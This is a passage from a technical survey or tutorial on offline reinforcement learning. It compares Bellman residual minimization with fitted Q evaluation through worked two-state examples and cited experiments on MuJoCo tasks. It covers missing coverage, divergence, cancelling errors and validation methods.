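Choosing a function class is difficult even with good coverage. Jiang and Xie (2025) consider two candidate functions, one of which is exactly $Q^\pi$. BRM cannot identify which one is $Q^\pi$ without also assuming a second class that contains the result of applying the Bellman operator to each. Someone who uses FQE to compare policies therefore has no standard way to choose FQE's settings.

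When the log records several actions, the analyst can test the features indirectly by removing one action's records, fitting the class to the rest, and comparing the values it gives to the removed action with those from the full data. A large gap is a good reason to distrust the features, while a small gap shows that they carried over to one action, which is some support for using them on another. The running example allows no such test, because the log records only $y$ in B.

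## What the fitting algorithm returns when many functions fit

BRM and FQE each return a single function, even when infinitely many satisfy the logged Bellman equations. A restrictive choice of features can leave only one candidate, as in the previous section, but a large neural network usually has enough weights to satisfy every logged equation in many ways. Which function the algorithm returns then depends on the initial weights and how it updates them.

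### Two answers from one log

In the two-state example, the log contains $(A,\text{go})$ and $(B,y)$, but the target policy takes action $x$ in B, which is missing from the log. Each of the three pairs has its own table entry, which starts at zero. Both algorithms use the exact expected Bellman errors, so there is no sampling noise.

Each FQE round replaces the entries of the observed pairs with their targets:

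$$Q(A,\text{go}) \leftarrow 1 + 0.45\,Q(A,\text{go}) + 0.45\,Q(B,x), \qquad Q(B,y) \leftarrow 0.9\,Q(A,\text{go}).$$

No record updates the missing pair's entry, as with Q-learning on a fixed log, so the entry stays at zero and FQE uses that value in every round. The estimates for $(A,\text{go})$ are 1, 1.45, 1.65, 1.74 and so on, converging to $1/0.55 \approx 1.82$, and those for $(B,y)$ converge to 1.64.

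BRM adjusts all three entries to shrink the two Bellman errors,

$$\epsilon_1 = 0.55\,Q(A,\text{go}) - 0.45\,Q(B,x) - 1, \qquad \epsilon_2 = Q(B,y) - 0.9\,Q(A,\text{go}).$$

At the start $\epsilon_1$ is −1 and $\epsilon_2$ is 0. There are two ways to bring $\epsilon_1$ up to zero, which are to raise $Q(A,\text{go})$ or to lower $Q(B,x)$. Gradient descent does both at once, in the proportion 0.55 to 0.45. The rise in $Q(A,\text{go})$ then makes $\epsilon_2$ negative, and gradient descent corrects that partly by raising $Q(B,y)$ and partly by lowering $Q(A,\text{go})$ again. The process settles at

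$$Q(A,\text{go}) = 0.82, \qquad Q(B,y) = 0.74, \qquad Q(B,x) = -1.22.$$

Both errors are now exactly zero, but the values are impossible. No reward in the example is negative, so no value can be −1.22, and the policy's value cannot be 0.82 when its first step alone gives a reward of 1. If $x$ behaves like $y$, the true value is 6.90. FQE's estimate of 1.82 is at least possible, since it is the lowest value consistent with the log.

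When gradient descent starts from zero, BRM returns the consistent function with the smallest sum of squared entries. Each gradient step adds multiples of $(0.55, 0, -0.45)$ and $(-0.9, 1, 0)$ to the table, since these are the coefficients of the three entries in the two errors. The consistent functions form a line perpendicular to both vectors, so gradient descent can only reach the point on that line nearest to zero. The sum of squared entries is 2.7 for BRM's answer, 6.0 for FQE's and 125 for the true function if $x$ acts like $y$. Choosing the smallest sum favours small values, but nothing about the environment makes small values more likely to be right.

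As long as each pair has at least one record, the number of records affects how fast the algorithms converge but not their limits. BRM's limit does depend on which pairs occur. If the log had no records of $(B,y)$, BRM would return 1.09 instead of 0.82, which makes little sense for policy evaluation because the target policy never takes $y$. FQE would still return 1.82.

### Other starting values

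Zero is only a convention. The table below repeats both calculations with every entry starting at 5 and at 10.

| Starting value of all entries | FQE: value of the policy | FQE: value of $(B,x)$ | BRM: value of the policy | BRM: value of $(B,x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 0 | 0.82 | −1.22 |
| 5 | 5.91 | 5 | 5.55 | 4.56 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10.27 | 10.33 |

FQE keeps its initial guess for the missing pair's value, so $z$ equals that guess. BRM returns the consistent function nearest to its starting table. Changing only the initial guess moves FQE's estimate across the whole range that the log leaves open, and moves BRM's estimate past both ends of that range.

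An analyst can change FQE's starting point by accident. Recording a visit as 0 and no visit as −1, instead of 1 and 0, lowers every policy's value by exactly 10 and changes no comparison between policies. But a table of zeros now corresponds to a value of 10 on the old scale, so FQE returns the highest possible value for the policy instead of the lowest.

The change of units also provides an easy test. The analyst adds a constant to all rewards, refits, and subtracts the constant times $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the result. If the estimate moves by more than the usual variation between runs, it depends partly on the starting values. An estimate that does not move is weaker evidence, because the network may extend its values to unrecorded pairs in the same wrong way each time.

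The result also depends on how FQE is implemented. A program that starts each round from the previous weights preserves the initial guess, while one that fits a fresh table from zero every round returns 1.82 whatever the first table contained.

### When pairs share weights

Pairs share weights in a network, unlike in a table. The simplest model of this is an overparameterised linear function, which has more weights than there are distinct recorded pairs and can satisfy all the logged equations exactly. *Understanding and Leveraging Overparameterization in Recursive Value Estimation* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) derives the solutions that the common algorithms converge to in this case.

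Let $M$ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the recorded pairs, $N$ the matrix of the expected features one step later, and $r_O$ the vector of rewards. The Bellman equations on the log are $M\theta = r_O + \gamma N\theta$. The pseudoinverse $M^\dagger$ turns a list of desired values at the recorded pairs into the smallest weights that produce them. Starting from zero weights, the limits are

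$$\theta_{\text{BRM}} = (M - \gamma N)^\dagger\, r_O, \qquad \theta_{\text{FQE}} = M^\dagger (I - \gamma N M^\dagger)^{-1} r_O,$$

where the FQE limit exists only if repeated multiplication by $\gamma N M^\dagger$ shrinks every vector towards zero. Temporal difference (TD) learning, which takes a single gradient step on the FQE loss and then recomputes the targets, has the same limit as FQE when it converges.

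Xiao and colleagues also express both answers as solutions of one problem. BRM finds the smallest weights that satisfy the logged equations. FQE does the same, with the single added condition that the weights be combinations of the recorded features. In the table, this condition forces the entry for $(B,x)$ to be zero.

To see what sharing does, give the example four weights:

$$Q(A,\text{go}) = \theta_1, \qquad Q(B,y) = c\,\theta_2 + \theta_3, \qquad Q(B,x) = c\,\theta_2 + \theta_4.$$

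The two actions in B share the weight $\theta_2$, and each also has a weight of its own. If regression from zero raises the value of $(B,y)$ to some number, it also raises the value of $(B,x)$ to $c^2/(1+c^2)$ times that number. This fraction is 0 when $c = 0$, as in the table, 1/2 when $c = 1$, and 9/10 when $c = 3$.

| Share of $y$'s value that carries over to $x$ | FQE: value of the policy | FQE: value of $(B,x)$ | BRM: value of the policy | BRM: value of $(B,x)$ |
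|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.82 | 0 | 0.82 | −1.22 |
| 1/2 | 2.88 | 1.29 | 0.63 | −1.45 |
| 9/10 | 5.39 | 4.37 | 0.41 | −1.72 |

The Bellman error on the log is zero in every cell. If $x$ acts like $y$, more sharing brings FQE closer to the true value of 6.90, but it moves BRM further away, because BRM can still use $\theta_4$ to lower its estimate for $(B,x)$. If a message instead leaves quiet members quiet, the true value is 1.82, and the same sharing makes FQE worse. We cannot check $c$ against the log, just as we could not check the feature $u$ in the previous section.

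Xiao and colleagues use the comparison to correct BRM. Before computing the Bellman error, they replace the next pair's features with the nearest combination of recorded features. Gradient descent on this corrected error does not diverge, and its limit is FQE's solution. They note that the value error can still be arbitrarily large where the condition for FQE's convergence fails.

That condition can fail in the example. If the features gave $(B,x)$ twice the value of $(B,y)$, every FQE round would multiply the error by about 1.15, and the estimates would grow without limit. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a sufficient condition that is easier to interpret, namely that no extrapolated next value can be larger in absolute value than the largest value at a recorded pair. The paper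 also corrects the earlier analysis of TD learning, which had left out a requirement for convergence.

One remedy for divergence in TD learning is a target network, a frozen copy of the weights that supplies the targets for many steps before the algorithm refreshes it. On a small problem by Leemon Baird, plain TD diverges even with more weights than states, multiplying the error by 1.12 per step. The factor is 0.9962 with a target network and 0.999981 with Bellman residual minimization (BRM), so reducing the error tenfold takes about 600 steps with the target network and about 120,000 with BRM. The target network doesn't change the solution, but it affects whether and how the updates reach it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the same point about models that infer people's preferences from their recorded decisions, and adds that a target network does not fix linear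 methods when off-policy data keep the updates from shrinking the error.

Che and colleagues go further for logs of complete runs by also taking the next action from the log. They weight each transition by how much more likely the target policy was to choose that action, and normalise the weights to add up to 1 at each pair. Every value that appears in a target then belongs to a recorded pair, so the method converges without any condition on the features. Their accuracy result assumes that the behaviour policy covers the target policy's actions, but in the running example it does not. In the log, the next action after each transition from A to B is $y$, which the target policy never chooses, so these transitions get weight zero. After normalisation the transitions from A to A carry all the weight, the equation becomes $Q(A,\text{go}) = 1 + 0.9\,Q(A,\text{go})$, and the method converges to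 10.

So three convergent methods, given the same log and the same zero start, return 0.82, 1.82 and 10.

Che and colleagues' error bound includes a term for this, which measures the part of the best weights that no combination of recorded features can express. In the table, that part is the true value of the missing pair. They also tested their methods on a four-room grid, using a log from a random policy and a target policy from a human player. Two of the variants drove the Bellman error on the log to zero, but the largest value error stayed well above zero.

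### Generalisation inside the training loop

Fujimoto and colleagues explain FQE's behaviour with neural networks through a condition under which one round improves the fit. Let $Q_2$ be the result of applying the Bellman operator to $Q_1$ at the recorded pairs. Their Proposition 5 says that if

$$\gamma \max_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \big|\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}[\Delta_{Q_1}(s',a')]\big| \;<\; \max_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \big|\Delta_{Q_1}(s,a)\big|,$$

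then the largest value error on the data is smaller for $Q_2$ than for $Q_1$. The proof takes one line. The reward cancels as in the uniqueness proof, which leaves $\Delta_{Q_2}(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{Q_1}(s',a')]$ at each recorded pair. The left side of the condition is therefore already the new largest error.

The targets only have to be accurate enough compared with the current fit, not in absolute terms, since the discount removes a tenth of their error at $\gamma = 0.9$. The condition concerns next pairs, many of which may be missing from the log, so whether it holds depends on how well the network extends its values to them.

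In the table version of the example, improvement stops because the error at $(B,x)$ never changes. Suppose $x$ acts like $y$. The value errors start at −6.90 at $(A,\text{go})$ and −6.21 at both pairs in B. After one round, the errors at the observed pairs are −5.90 at $(A,\text{go})$ and −6.21 at $(B,y)$, so the largest error has fallen in size from 6.90 to 6.21. Each later round sets the error at $(A,\text{go})$ to 0.45 times its previous value plus 0.45 times the −6.21 at $(B,x)$, and this converges to −5.08. There the condition holds with equality and improvement stops. With sharing, the error at $(B,x)$ shrinks along with the error at $(B,y)$, so FQE can keep improving for longer.

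An analyst cannot verify the condition, because both sides contain value errors, but it helps explain what FQE relies on. An ordinary prediction model has to generalise after training, on new cases, whereas FQE needs good generalisation during training, because the network's estimates for unrecorded pairs become the targets of the next round. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that a network's features are unlikely to be relevant early in training, when FQE first depends on them, and expect this to make FQE more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

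A network's features may also deteriorate. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that repeatedly regressing a network onto its own earlier outputs lowers the rank of its features, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. The rank fell on Atari games and simulated control tasks, with both fixed datasets and newly collected data, and performance typically fell with it. The linear theory above holds the features fixed, so it cannot describe this effect.

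BRM has the opposite difficulty, since it can overwrite even a good guess at an unrecorded pair in order to balance the equation.

### Five simulated robots

In 2022, Fujimoto and colleagues compared the two methods on five standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which a simulated body learns to run or walk. The target policy in each task was a deterministic expert that they had trained for three million steps. To generate the logs, they added noise to the expert's behaviour. At noise level $n$, the behaviour policy took a uniformly random action with probability $n$, and otherwise the expert's action plus normal noise with standard deviation $n$, where actions range from −1 to 1. They collected a million transitions at each level from 0.1 to 0.5. Because the actions are continuous, the logs contained almost none of the next state-action pairs that the Bellman equation refers to.

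BRM and FQE used the same network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the same settings, including a discount factor of 0.99. The dynamics and the target policy are deterministic, so a single transition gives the exact Bellman error, and the bias that random next states usually cause in BRM could not explain the results. The researchers measured the true value of a state-action pair by resetting the simulator to it and running the expert for 1,000 steps.

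The table shows results for the lowest and highest noise levels. Bellman error is the mean square over 1,000 held-out transitions from the same behaviour policy. Value error is the mean absolute error divided by the average true value in the task, so 0.50 means a typical estimate is off by half that average.

| Task | Noise | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
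|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1375.71 | 0.13 |
| | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.1 | 3.50 | 0.47 | 17.56 | 0.03 |
| | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 169.78 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.1 | 2.10 | 0.37 | 88.75 | 0.04 |
| | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 35.38 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.1 | 5.36 | 0.81 | 838.39 | 0.11 |
| | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 343.37 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
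| | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

FQE had lower value error but higher Bellman error than BRM in all 25 combinations of task and noise level. On Humanoid at noise 0.1, its mean squared Bellman error was 260 times BRM's, while its value error was less than a twentieth of BRM's. FQE's Bellman errors look large partly because they are squared and the values themselves are large. The average true values range from about 390 to 1,380 across the tasks, and a mean squared Bellman error of 137.83 corresponds to a typical error of about 12.

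FQE's value error stayed within 0.1 of its level on the expert's data in 15 of the 25 cases, including all ten at noise 0.1 and 0.2. BRM's never did, although BRM was reasonably accurate on the expert's data, with a value error of at most 0.16. As the noise grew from 0.1 to 0.5, BRM's Bellman error fell in every task, by a factor of between 7 and 22, while its value error rose in three tasks and fell in two. When the BRM fits from all noise levels were pooled and tested on data at noise 0.1, the correlation between the two errors was negative in every task, from −0.46 to −0.83, so choosing the fit with the lowest Bellman error would have tended to give a less accurate value estimate.

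The comparison makes FQE look better than it should, because the researchers left out of the averages several HalfCheetah runs, at noise 0.1 and 0.2, in which FQE diverged. They say this does not affect their conclusion, which is about the Bellman error and not about which method is better. Divergence is visible when it happens, but it is still a practical problem for an analyst with a single log.

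BRM's wrong estimates tended towards zero and were typically closer to the behaviour policy's value than to the target policy's. The smallest-norm result would lead one to expect the tendency towards zero, although that result holds for linear functions and these were neural networks. The researchers also used BRM to evaluate a weaker target policy, trained for a tenth as long as the expert. On the noisiest logs, BRM gave both policies the same estimate. This is a worse problem for policy evaluation than the tendency towards zero, because estimates that do not change with the policy cannot be used to compare policies.

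### Later work on BRM

BRM still has supporters because it minimises one fixed objective, which makes it more stable than FQE, whose targets change from round to round. In the same year, Xiao and colleagues found that BRM does not always do worse in practice and that its disadvantage can sometimes be removed. They trained policies on fixed datasets from random behaviour in four small control problems. On Acrobot and Reacher, penalising the part of the final layer's weights that lies outside the span of the recorded features closed the gap between BRM and TD. On Cartpole, plain BRM did better than plain TD. They measured how well the learned policies performed, not how accurately their values were estimated.

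Kang and Jang (2025), in *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, study how fast BRM's error falls with more data when the goal is to find a good policy. They use a smoothed Bellman equation that rewards some randomness in the choice of actions, and they fit a second function to remove the noise from the loss. They prove a bound on the excess squared Bellman error that falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ independent records, under conditions that neural networks can satisfy. Ten times the data cuts this bound tenfold, compared with about threefold for the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bounds in several earlier analyses.

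This rate applies to Bellman error under the distribution of the log. In the running example, the function that values the policy at 0.82 has zero Bellman error under that distribution, so no rate of this kind, however fast, can rule it out. Kang and Jang state that guarantees for the policy itself also need coverage assumptions.

*Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (Lee and Yang, 2026) proves a stronger link between the two errors. Its objective sums the squared error in the Bellman optimality equation over every state-action pair. A function's distance from the true optimal values is at most $\sqrt{m}/(1-\gamma)$ times the size of its Bellman error, where $m$ is the number of pairs. With three pairs and $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is about 17. The paper also proves that suitable gradient methods reach a stationary point of this objective, even where approximate dynamic programming,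 the family that includes FQE, may fail to converge.

The bound is possible because the sum covers every pair. In the running example, that sum would include $(B,x)$, where BRM's answer has a Bellman error of $-1.22 - 0.74 = -1.96$ if $x$ acts like $y$. Gradient descent could correct this error only with the reward and next state of $x$, which the log does not contain. Lee and Yang describe BRM as often less efficient in practice. They also recount two earlier results that are consistent with the experiments above. Bruno Scherrer showed in 2010 that either BRM or the TD solution can be more accurate in small problems, and Matthieu Geist and colleagues found in 2017 that the Bellman error can be a poor guide to a policy's quality unless the data match the pairs that the best policy visits.

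## Telling missing coverage apart from divergence, noise and cancelling errors

A fitted Q-function can be wrong for reasons other than missing coverage. An analyst who confuses missing coverage with another failure may choose a remedy that cannot work, such as collecting more records of state-action pairs that the log already contains. The table lists five failures that are easy to mistake for one another.

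| Failure | What goes wrong | What the analyst sees | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | The policy reaches pairs without records | Bellman error near zero on the log | Follow the policy's moves from the starting states; refit from other starting values |
| Divergence | Each FQE round enlarges the error | Values and Bellman error grow from round to round | Compare the changes between successive rounds |
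| Cancelling errors | Successive pairs are wrong by similar amounts | Small Bellman error that is not quite zero | Divide the largest Bellman error by $1-\gamma$ |
| Double sampling | Squaring the error of a random next state adds a noise term | Squared loss that stays above zero, fitted values that are too flat | Regress the errors on the pair |
| States that look alike | The recorded state omits something that affects what follows | Bellman error near zero on the log | Check whether earlier steps help to predict the next one |

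### Divergence with every state in the log

The counterexample from the first section, in which FQE diverges despite unlimited data, goes back to *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996). It has two states with one action each, and both states lead to the second one. The function class has one parameter $\theta$, and the states have features 1 and 2, so their fitted values are $\theta$ and $2\theta$. Every reward is zero, so the true values correspond to $\theta = 0$. Half of the records come from each state.

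Since the next state is always the second one, both targets in an FQE round equal $2\gamma\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the current parameter. The new parameter minimises

$$\tfrac12(\theta - 2\gamma\theta_k)^2 + \tfrac12(2\theta - 2\gamma\theta_k)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $5\theta = 6\gamma\theta_k$, so

$$\theta_{k+1} = 1.2\,\gamma\,\theta_k.$$

The parameter $\theta$ grows without limit whenever $\gamma$ is above 5/6. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each round multiplies $\theta$ by 1.08, so a starting value of 1 grows to about 2,200 after 100 rounds. This happens even though the log isn't missing any data. Its two Bellman equations are $\theta = 2\gamma\theta$ and $2\theta = 2\gamma\theta$, and only $\theta = 0$ satisfies both.

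The values diverge because the two states have equal targets, but the class cannot give them equal values other than zero. The regression puts the second state's value 20 percent above its target. The next round's targets are computed from that value, and discounting removes only 10 percent, so the values grow each round. BRM returns zero here because its loss is proportional to $\theta^2$.

Whether FQE converges depends on the shares of the two states in the log. If the first state's share is $w$, the factor per round is $2\gamma(2-w)/(4-3w)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this is 1.52 for a share of 90 percent, as in the variant by Perdomo and colleagues from an earlier section, and exactly 1 for a share of one third. A policy that starts in the first state spends 10 percent of its discounted time there. Weighting the records to match this share lowers the factor to 0.92, so FQE converges.

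Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved a general version for linear classes. TD learning converges if states appear in the data as often as the policy visits them in the long run, but can diverge otherwise. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q Evaluation Without Bellman Completeness via Stationary Weighting*, extend the idea to FQE. The Bellman operator replaces an error function $h$ with $\gamma$ times its average over the next pairs, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Under the long-run distribution, the next pairs are distributed like the current ones, so the root mean square of $h$ falls to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. Regression with the same weights cannot undo this. Under the log's distribution, the next pairs may be the ones where $h$ is large. In the counterexample, the mean square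 of the fitted values is $2.5\,\theta^2$ over the records and $4\,\theta^2$ over their next states.

Van der Laan and Kallus tested the remedy on random environments with 100 states and a linear class that contained the true function. Plain FQE diverged for discount factors above about 0.92, while the weighted version converged up to 0.99. At lower discount factors the weighted version was sometimes slightly less accurate, because it relies heavily on a few records. They used the exact weights. An analyst would have to estimate them, and they describe stable estimation as difficult. The weights exist only if the log covers the states and actions the policy visits in the long run.

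Divergence and missing coverage can also occur together. Suppose the one-parameter class for the running example has features 1 for $(A,\text{go})$, 0.9 for $(B,y)$ and 1.5 for the missing pair $(B,x)$. If two thirds of the records come from $(A,\text{go})$, each FQE round multiplies the error by 1.09. LSTD avoids the divergence by solving the equations directly, but the only solution gives the policy an impossible value of −8. Reweighting doesn't help either, because $(B,x)$ has no record to weight.

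A practical test for divergence is whether the ratio of successive changes in the estimate stays above 1. The ratio is 1.08 in the counterexample and 0.45 in the table version of the running example, where the estimates run 1, 1.45, 1.65. The test fails if the program cuts off values outside the possible range. Suppose the analyst in the counterexample knows only that values lie between 0 and 10, and replaces any larger next value with 10. Starting from $\theta = 1$, the parameter then settles at 5.4, and the fit seems to have converged. The Bellman error still shows the problem, since the first state's value is 5.4 and its target is 9. A fit that is wrong only because of missing coverage can match all its targets.

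### Errors that cancel

With complete coverage, zero Bellman error everywhere implies zero value error, but a small Bellman error doesn't imply a small value error. The Bellman error at a pair is the value error there minus $\gamma$ times the expected value error one step later. If a function is too high by the same amount $c$ at every pair, most of the error cancels and the Bellman error is only

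$$c - \gamma c = (1-\gamma)\,c.$$

In the running example, suppose $x$ acts like $y$ and the log now contains $x$. Adding 1 to all three true values raises the estimate of the policy's value from 6.90 to 7.90 and gives a Bellman error of 0.1 at every pair. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an offset of 100 gives a Bellman error of only 1. Fujimoto and colleagues compare this offset function with one whose value errors are +1 or −1 at random. The second function's expected absolute Bellman error is also 1, although its value errors are a hundred times smaller.

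Their Proposition 4 gives the possible range:

$$\frac{\max|\epsilon_Q|}{1+\gamma} \;\le\; \max|\Delta_Q| \;\le\; \frac{\max|\epsilon_Q|}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest value error is between about 0.5 and 100 times the largest Bellman error. It reaches the upper limit when the value error is a constant offset. It reaches the lower limit when the value error switches sign at every step, because the sizes of the error at one step and the discounted error at the next then add up in the Bellman error.

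The proposition also states the same limits for average errors under the policy's occupancy, but the proof of the upper limit assumes that the next pairs have the same distribution as the current ones. This assumption holds for long-run frequencies but generally fails for discounted occupancies. For example, suppose one state leads to a second, which leads back to itself, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and Bellman errors of 0 and 1, respectively. The value errors are then 9 and 10. A policy that starts in the first state has occupancies of 0.1 and 0.9, so its average value error is 9.9, which exceeds the stated limit of $0.9/0.1 = 9$. The bound on the largest errors holds in general.

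To see how much errors cancel in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions on a single run of the expert policy in each of their simulated robot tasks. They treated the end of the run as terminal, so the 1,000 transitions included every relevant state-action pair. They used BRM, FQE and plain regression on the discounted sum of rewards that followed each pair. The table gives average absolute errors.

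| Task | BRM: Bellman error | BRM: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error | Regression on returns: Bellman error | Regression on returns: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41 | 23.39 | 0.76 | 8.89 | 2.76 | 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07 | 5.54 | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.16 | 8.87 | 0.16 | 1.92 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42 | 16.02 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
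| Humanoid | 0.12 | 4.50 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

BRM had the highest value error in every task. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the ranking of the three methods by Bellman error was the reverse of their ranking by value error. The ratio of value error to Bellman error ranged from 0.72 to 77, so both ends of the theoretical range are relevant.

The Bellman error was more useful for comparing fits from the same algorithm. Fujimoto and colleagues pooled value functions trained on logs with different amounts of noise and measured their Bellman error and value error on the expert's data. For BRM, the correlation was at least 0.74 in every task. For FQE, it was between 0.72 and 0.81 in four tasks but 0.11 in Humanoid. Fits from one algorithm probably have similar biases, so their Bellman errors leave out a similar share of the value error.

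An analyst with good coverage can guard against cancellation by checking that the largest absolute Bellman error, divided by $1-\gamma$, is tolerably small. At $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping this bound on the value error to 1 requires Bellman errors no larger than 0.01.

A second check averages the Bellman errors without squaring them, which preserves their signs. By the telescoping identity, this average under the policy's occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$, equals the error in the policy's value. In the running example, the offset of 1 gives $0.1/0.1 = 1$. If the data come from another policy, the analyst must first estimate the ratio of each pair's occupancy to its share of the log, which again requires coverage.

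### One sampled next state

The BRM loss squares the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the Bellman error computed with the one next state that the record happens to contain. If the reward is fixed, the average of the squared TD error at a pair is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma Q(s',a'))^2\big] = \epsilon_Q(s,a)^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(Q(s',a') \mid s,a\big).$$

The variance depends on $Q$, so minimising the left side favours functions that give similar values to all possible next states. Reward noise that is independent of the next state only adds a constant, so it does not change which $Q$ minimises the left side.

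For a worked case, suppose that $x$ pays 0 and leaves the member in B, and that the log contains equal numbers of records of $(A,\text{go})$ and $(B,x)$. The log then covers the policy completely. Write $a$ for the fitted value of $(A,\text{go})$ and $b$ for that of $(B,x)$. The records of $y$ do not matter here, since the value of $(B,y)$ can adjust to fit them exactly. With unlimited data, BRM minimises

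$$(0.55a - 0.45b - 1)^2 + 0.2025\,(a-b)^2 + (0.1b)^2.$$

The middle term is the variance, since go leads to A or B with equal probability. At the true values, $a = 1.82$ and $b = 0$, the other two terms are zero, but the variance term is 0.67. The loss is lowest at $a = 3.64$ and $b = 2.86$, where it is 0.29. BRM therefore gives twice the correct value for the policy, and more data would only bring its estimate closer to this wrong value.

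FQE returns 1.82 on the same log. Its targets come from a frozen copy of the Q-function, so their variance does not depend on the function being fitted. The bias also disappears if the environment is deterministic.

Baird's remedy of using two independent next states works because the average product of two independent TD errors from the same state-action pair is the squared Bellman error. A log that contains the same pair more than once can supply these next states without a simulator. With continuous measurements, pairs rarely repeat, but the analyst can instead fit a regression that predicts the TD error from the pair. The predicted part estimates the Bellman error, and the rest is noise. If the TD error cannot be predicted from the pair, a large squared loss is not evidence against the function.

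### States that look alike in the log

All the calculations so far assume that the recorded state contains everything that affects the reward and the next state. If it doesn't, one recorded pair may stand for several real ones, and a fitted function can satisfy the Bellman equation on the log and still give the wrong value.

Suppose that in state B, the first message of a quiet spell brings the member back to A with probability 1/2, and later messages never do. Holding back always brings the member back to A. The old rule tossed a coin at every step in B between sending ($x$) and holding back ($y$), so the log contains many records of both, but the recorded state doesn't show whether the member has already received a message in that spell. One third of the records of $x$ in B are followed by a return to A. An analyst who uses this fraction gets a value of 4.71 for the policy that always sends.

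The true value is 2.88, because under that policy a member who ignores the first message never returns. Coverage appears complete, the data are unlimited and the Bellman error computed from the recorded states is zero. Refitting from other starting values would give 4.71 each time. The analyst can detect the problem by splitting the records of $x$ by the previous action. The return rate is 0 after a message in the previous step and 1/2 otherwise. If the recorded state were complete, the previous action would make no difference.

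Sometimes even the history does not help. Fujimoto and colleagues refer to an example in Sutton and Barto's textbook in which the Bellman error is not learnable from data. There is one action, and the log shows two observations, A and B. After A the reward is 0 and B follows. After B, with equal probability, either the reward is 1 and A follows, or the reward is −1 and B follows. Two environments produce exactly these records:

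- In the simpler environment, B is a single state with random outcomes.
- In the other, B stands for two states. One always pays 1 and leads to A. The other always pays −1 and leads to either of the two B states with equal probability. A also leads to either of them with equal probability.

The function that is zero everywhere has zero Bellman error in the simpler environment. In the other environment, its Bellman error is −1 in one B state, 1 in the second B state and 0 in the remaining state. The process spends a third of its time in each of these three states, so the mean squared Bellman error is 2/3. Both environments produce the same distribution of observation and reward sequences, so no amount of data can show which figure is correct.

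The function that minimises the Bellman error also differs between the two environments. At $\gamma = 0.9$, it is zero everywhere in the simpler environment, but in the three-state environment it gives −0.33 to A and 0.17 to both B states. The true value of A is zero in both environments, so an analyst who knew the real Bellman error in the three-state environment and minimised it would estimate A's value less accurately than one who used only the observations.

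### Refitting from other starting values

The previous section showed that when a pair is missing, the FQE and BRM estimates depend on their starting values. An analyst can test for this by shifting the rewards, as described there, or by refitting with another random seed. If the estimate moves while the Bellman error on the log stays near zero, the log does not determine the policy's value. If the estimate moves and the Bellman error is larger, the result is harder to interpret, because training may just have stopped too early.

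Agreement between fits is much weaker evidence. Fujimoto and colleagues trained BRM ten times on each of their logs, using different random seeds. The final estimates varied so little that the error bars in their plot are hard to see, although these were the same inaccurate fits described in the previous section. Changing the seed changes a network's individual weights, but its initial outputs are usually small each time. Shifting the rewards is therefore a better test, and the analyst can strengthen it by also changing the architecture and the training method. Even then, all the fits may share a bias.

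The test also fails to detect pairs with too few records. In the running example, suppose that $x$ leads back to A, brings a visit half the time, and appears once in the log. With a separate table entry for each pair, FQE gives the same answer from every starting value. That answer is 6.90 if the single record shows no visit and 10 if it shows one, while the true value is 8.45. Counting the records of $x$ would reveal the problem.

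Refitting to resampled copies of the log measures how much the estimate would vary with another log from the same source. If the log has 1,000 records of $(A,\text{go})$ and none of $x$, and the table starts at zero, resampling gives an estimate of 1.82 with a standard error of about 0.05. No resampled copy contains $x$ either, so the standard error does not reflect the range of values, from 1.82 to 10, that are consistent with the log.

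### Choosing among fitted functions

An analyst often has to choose among many candidate functions, fitted with different networks, learning rates and training times. In ordinary prediction, the analyst can choose by held-out error, but Fujimoto and colleagues argue against using the Bellman error on held-out records in this way. Besides the negative correlation for BRM reported in the previous section, they found that the loss FQE minimises is no better as a measure. They add that any criterion computed from an incomplete log will fail in some cases, because some function with zero Bellman error on that log is always arbitrarily wrong.

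Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, reply that earlier work gave up on the Bellman error partly because it estimated that error poorly, by squaring TD errors. Their method, Supervised Bellman Validation, trains the candidates on 80 percent of the recorded runs. For each candidate, it fits a regression that predicts the right side of the Bellman equation from the state-action pair. The score is the mean squared difference between the candidate and this prediction on the remaining runs. *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) objects that such schemes still require someone to choose a function class for the extra regression. Zitovsky and colleagues answer that held-out error can be used to choose the class, because the regression is an ordinary prediction problem.

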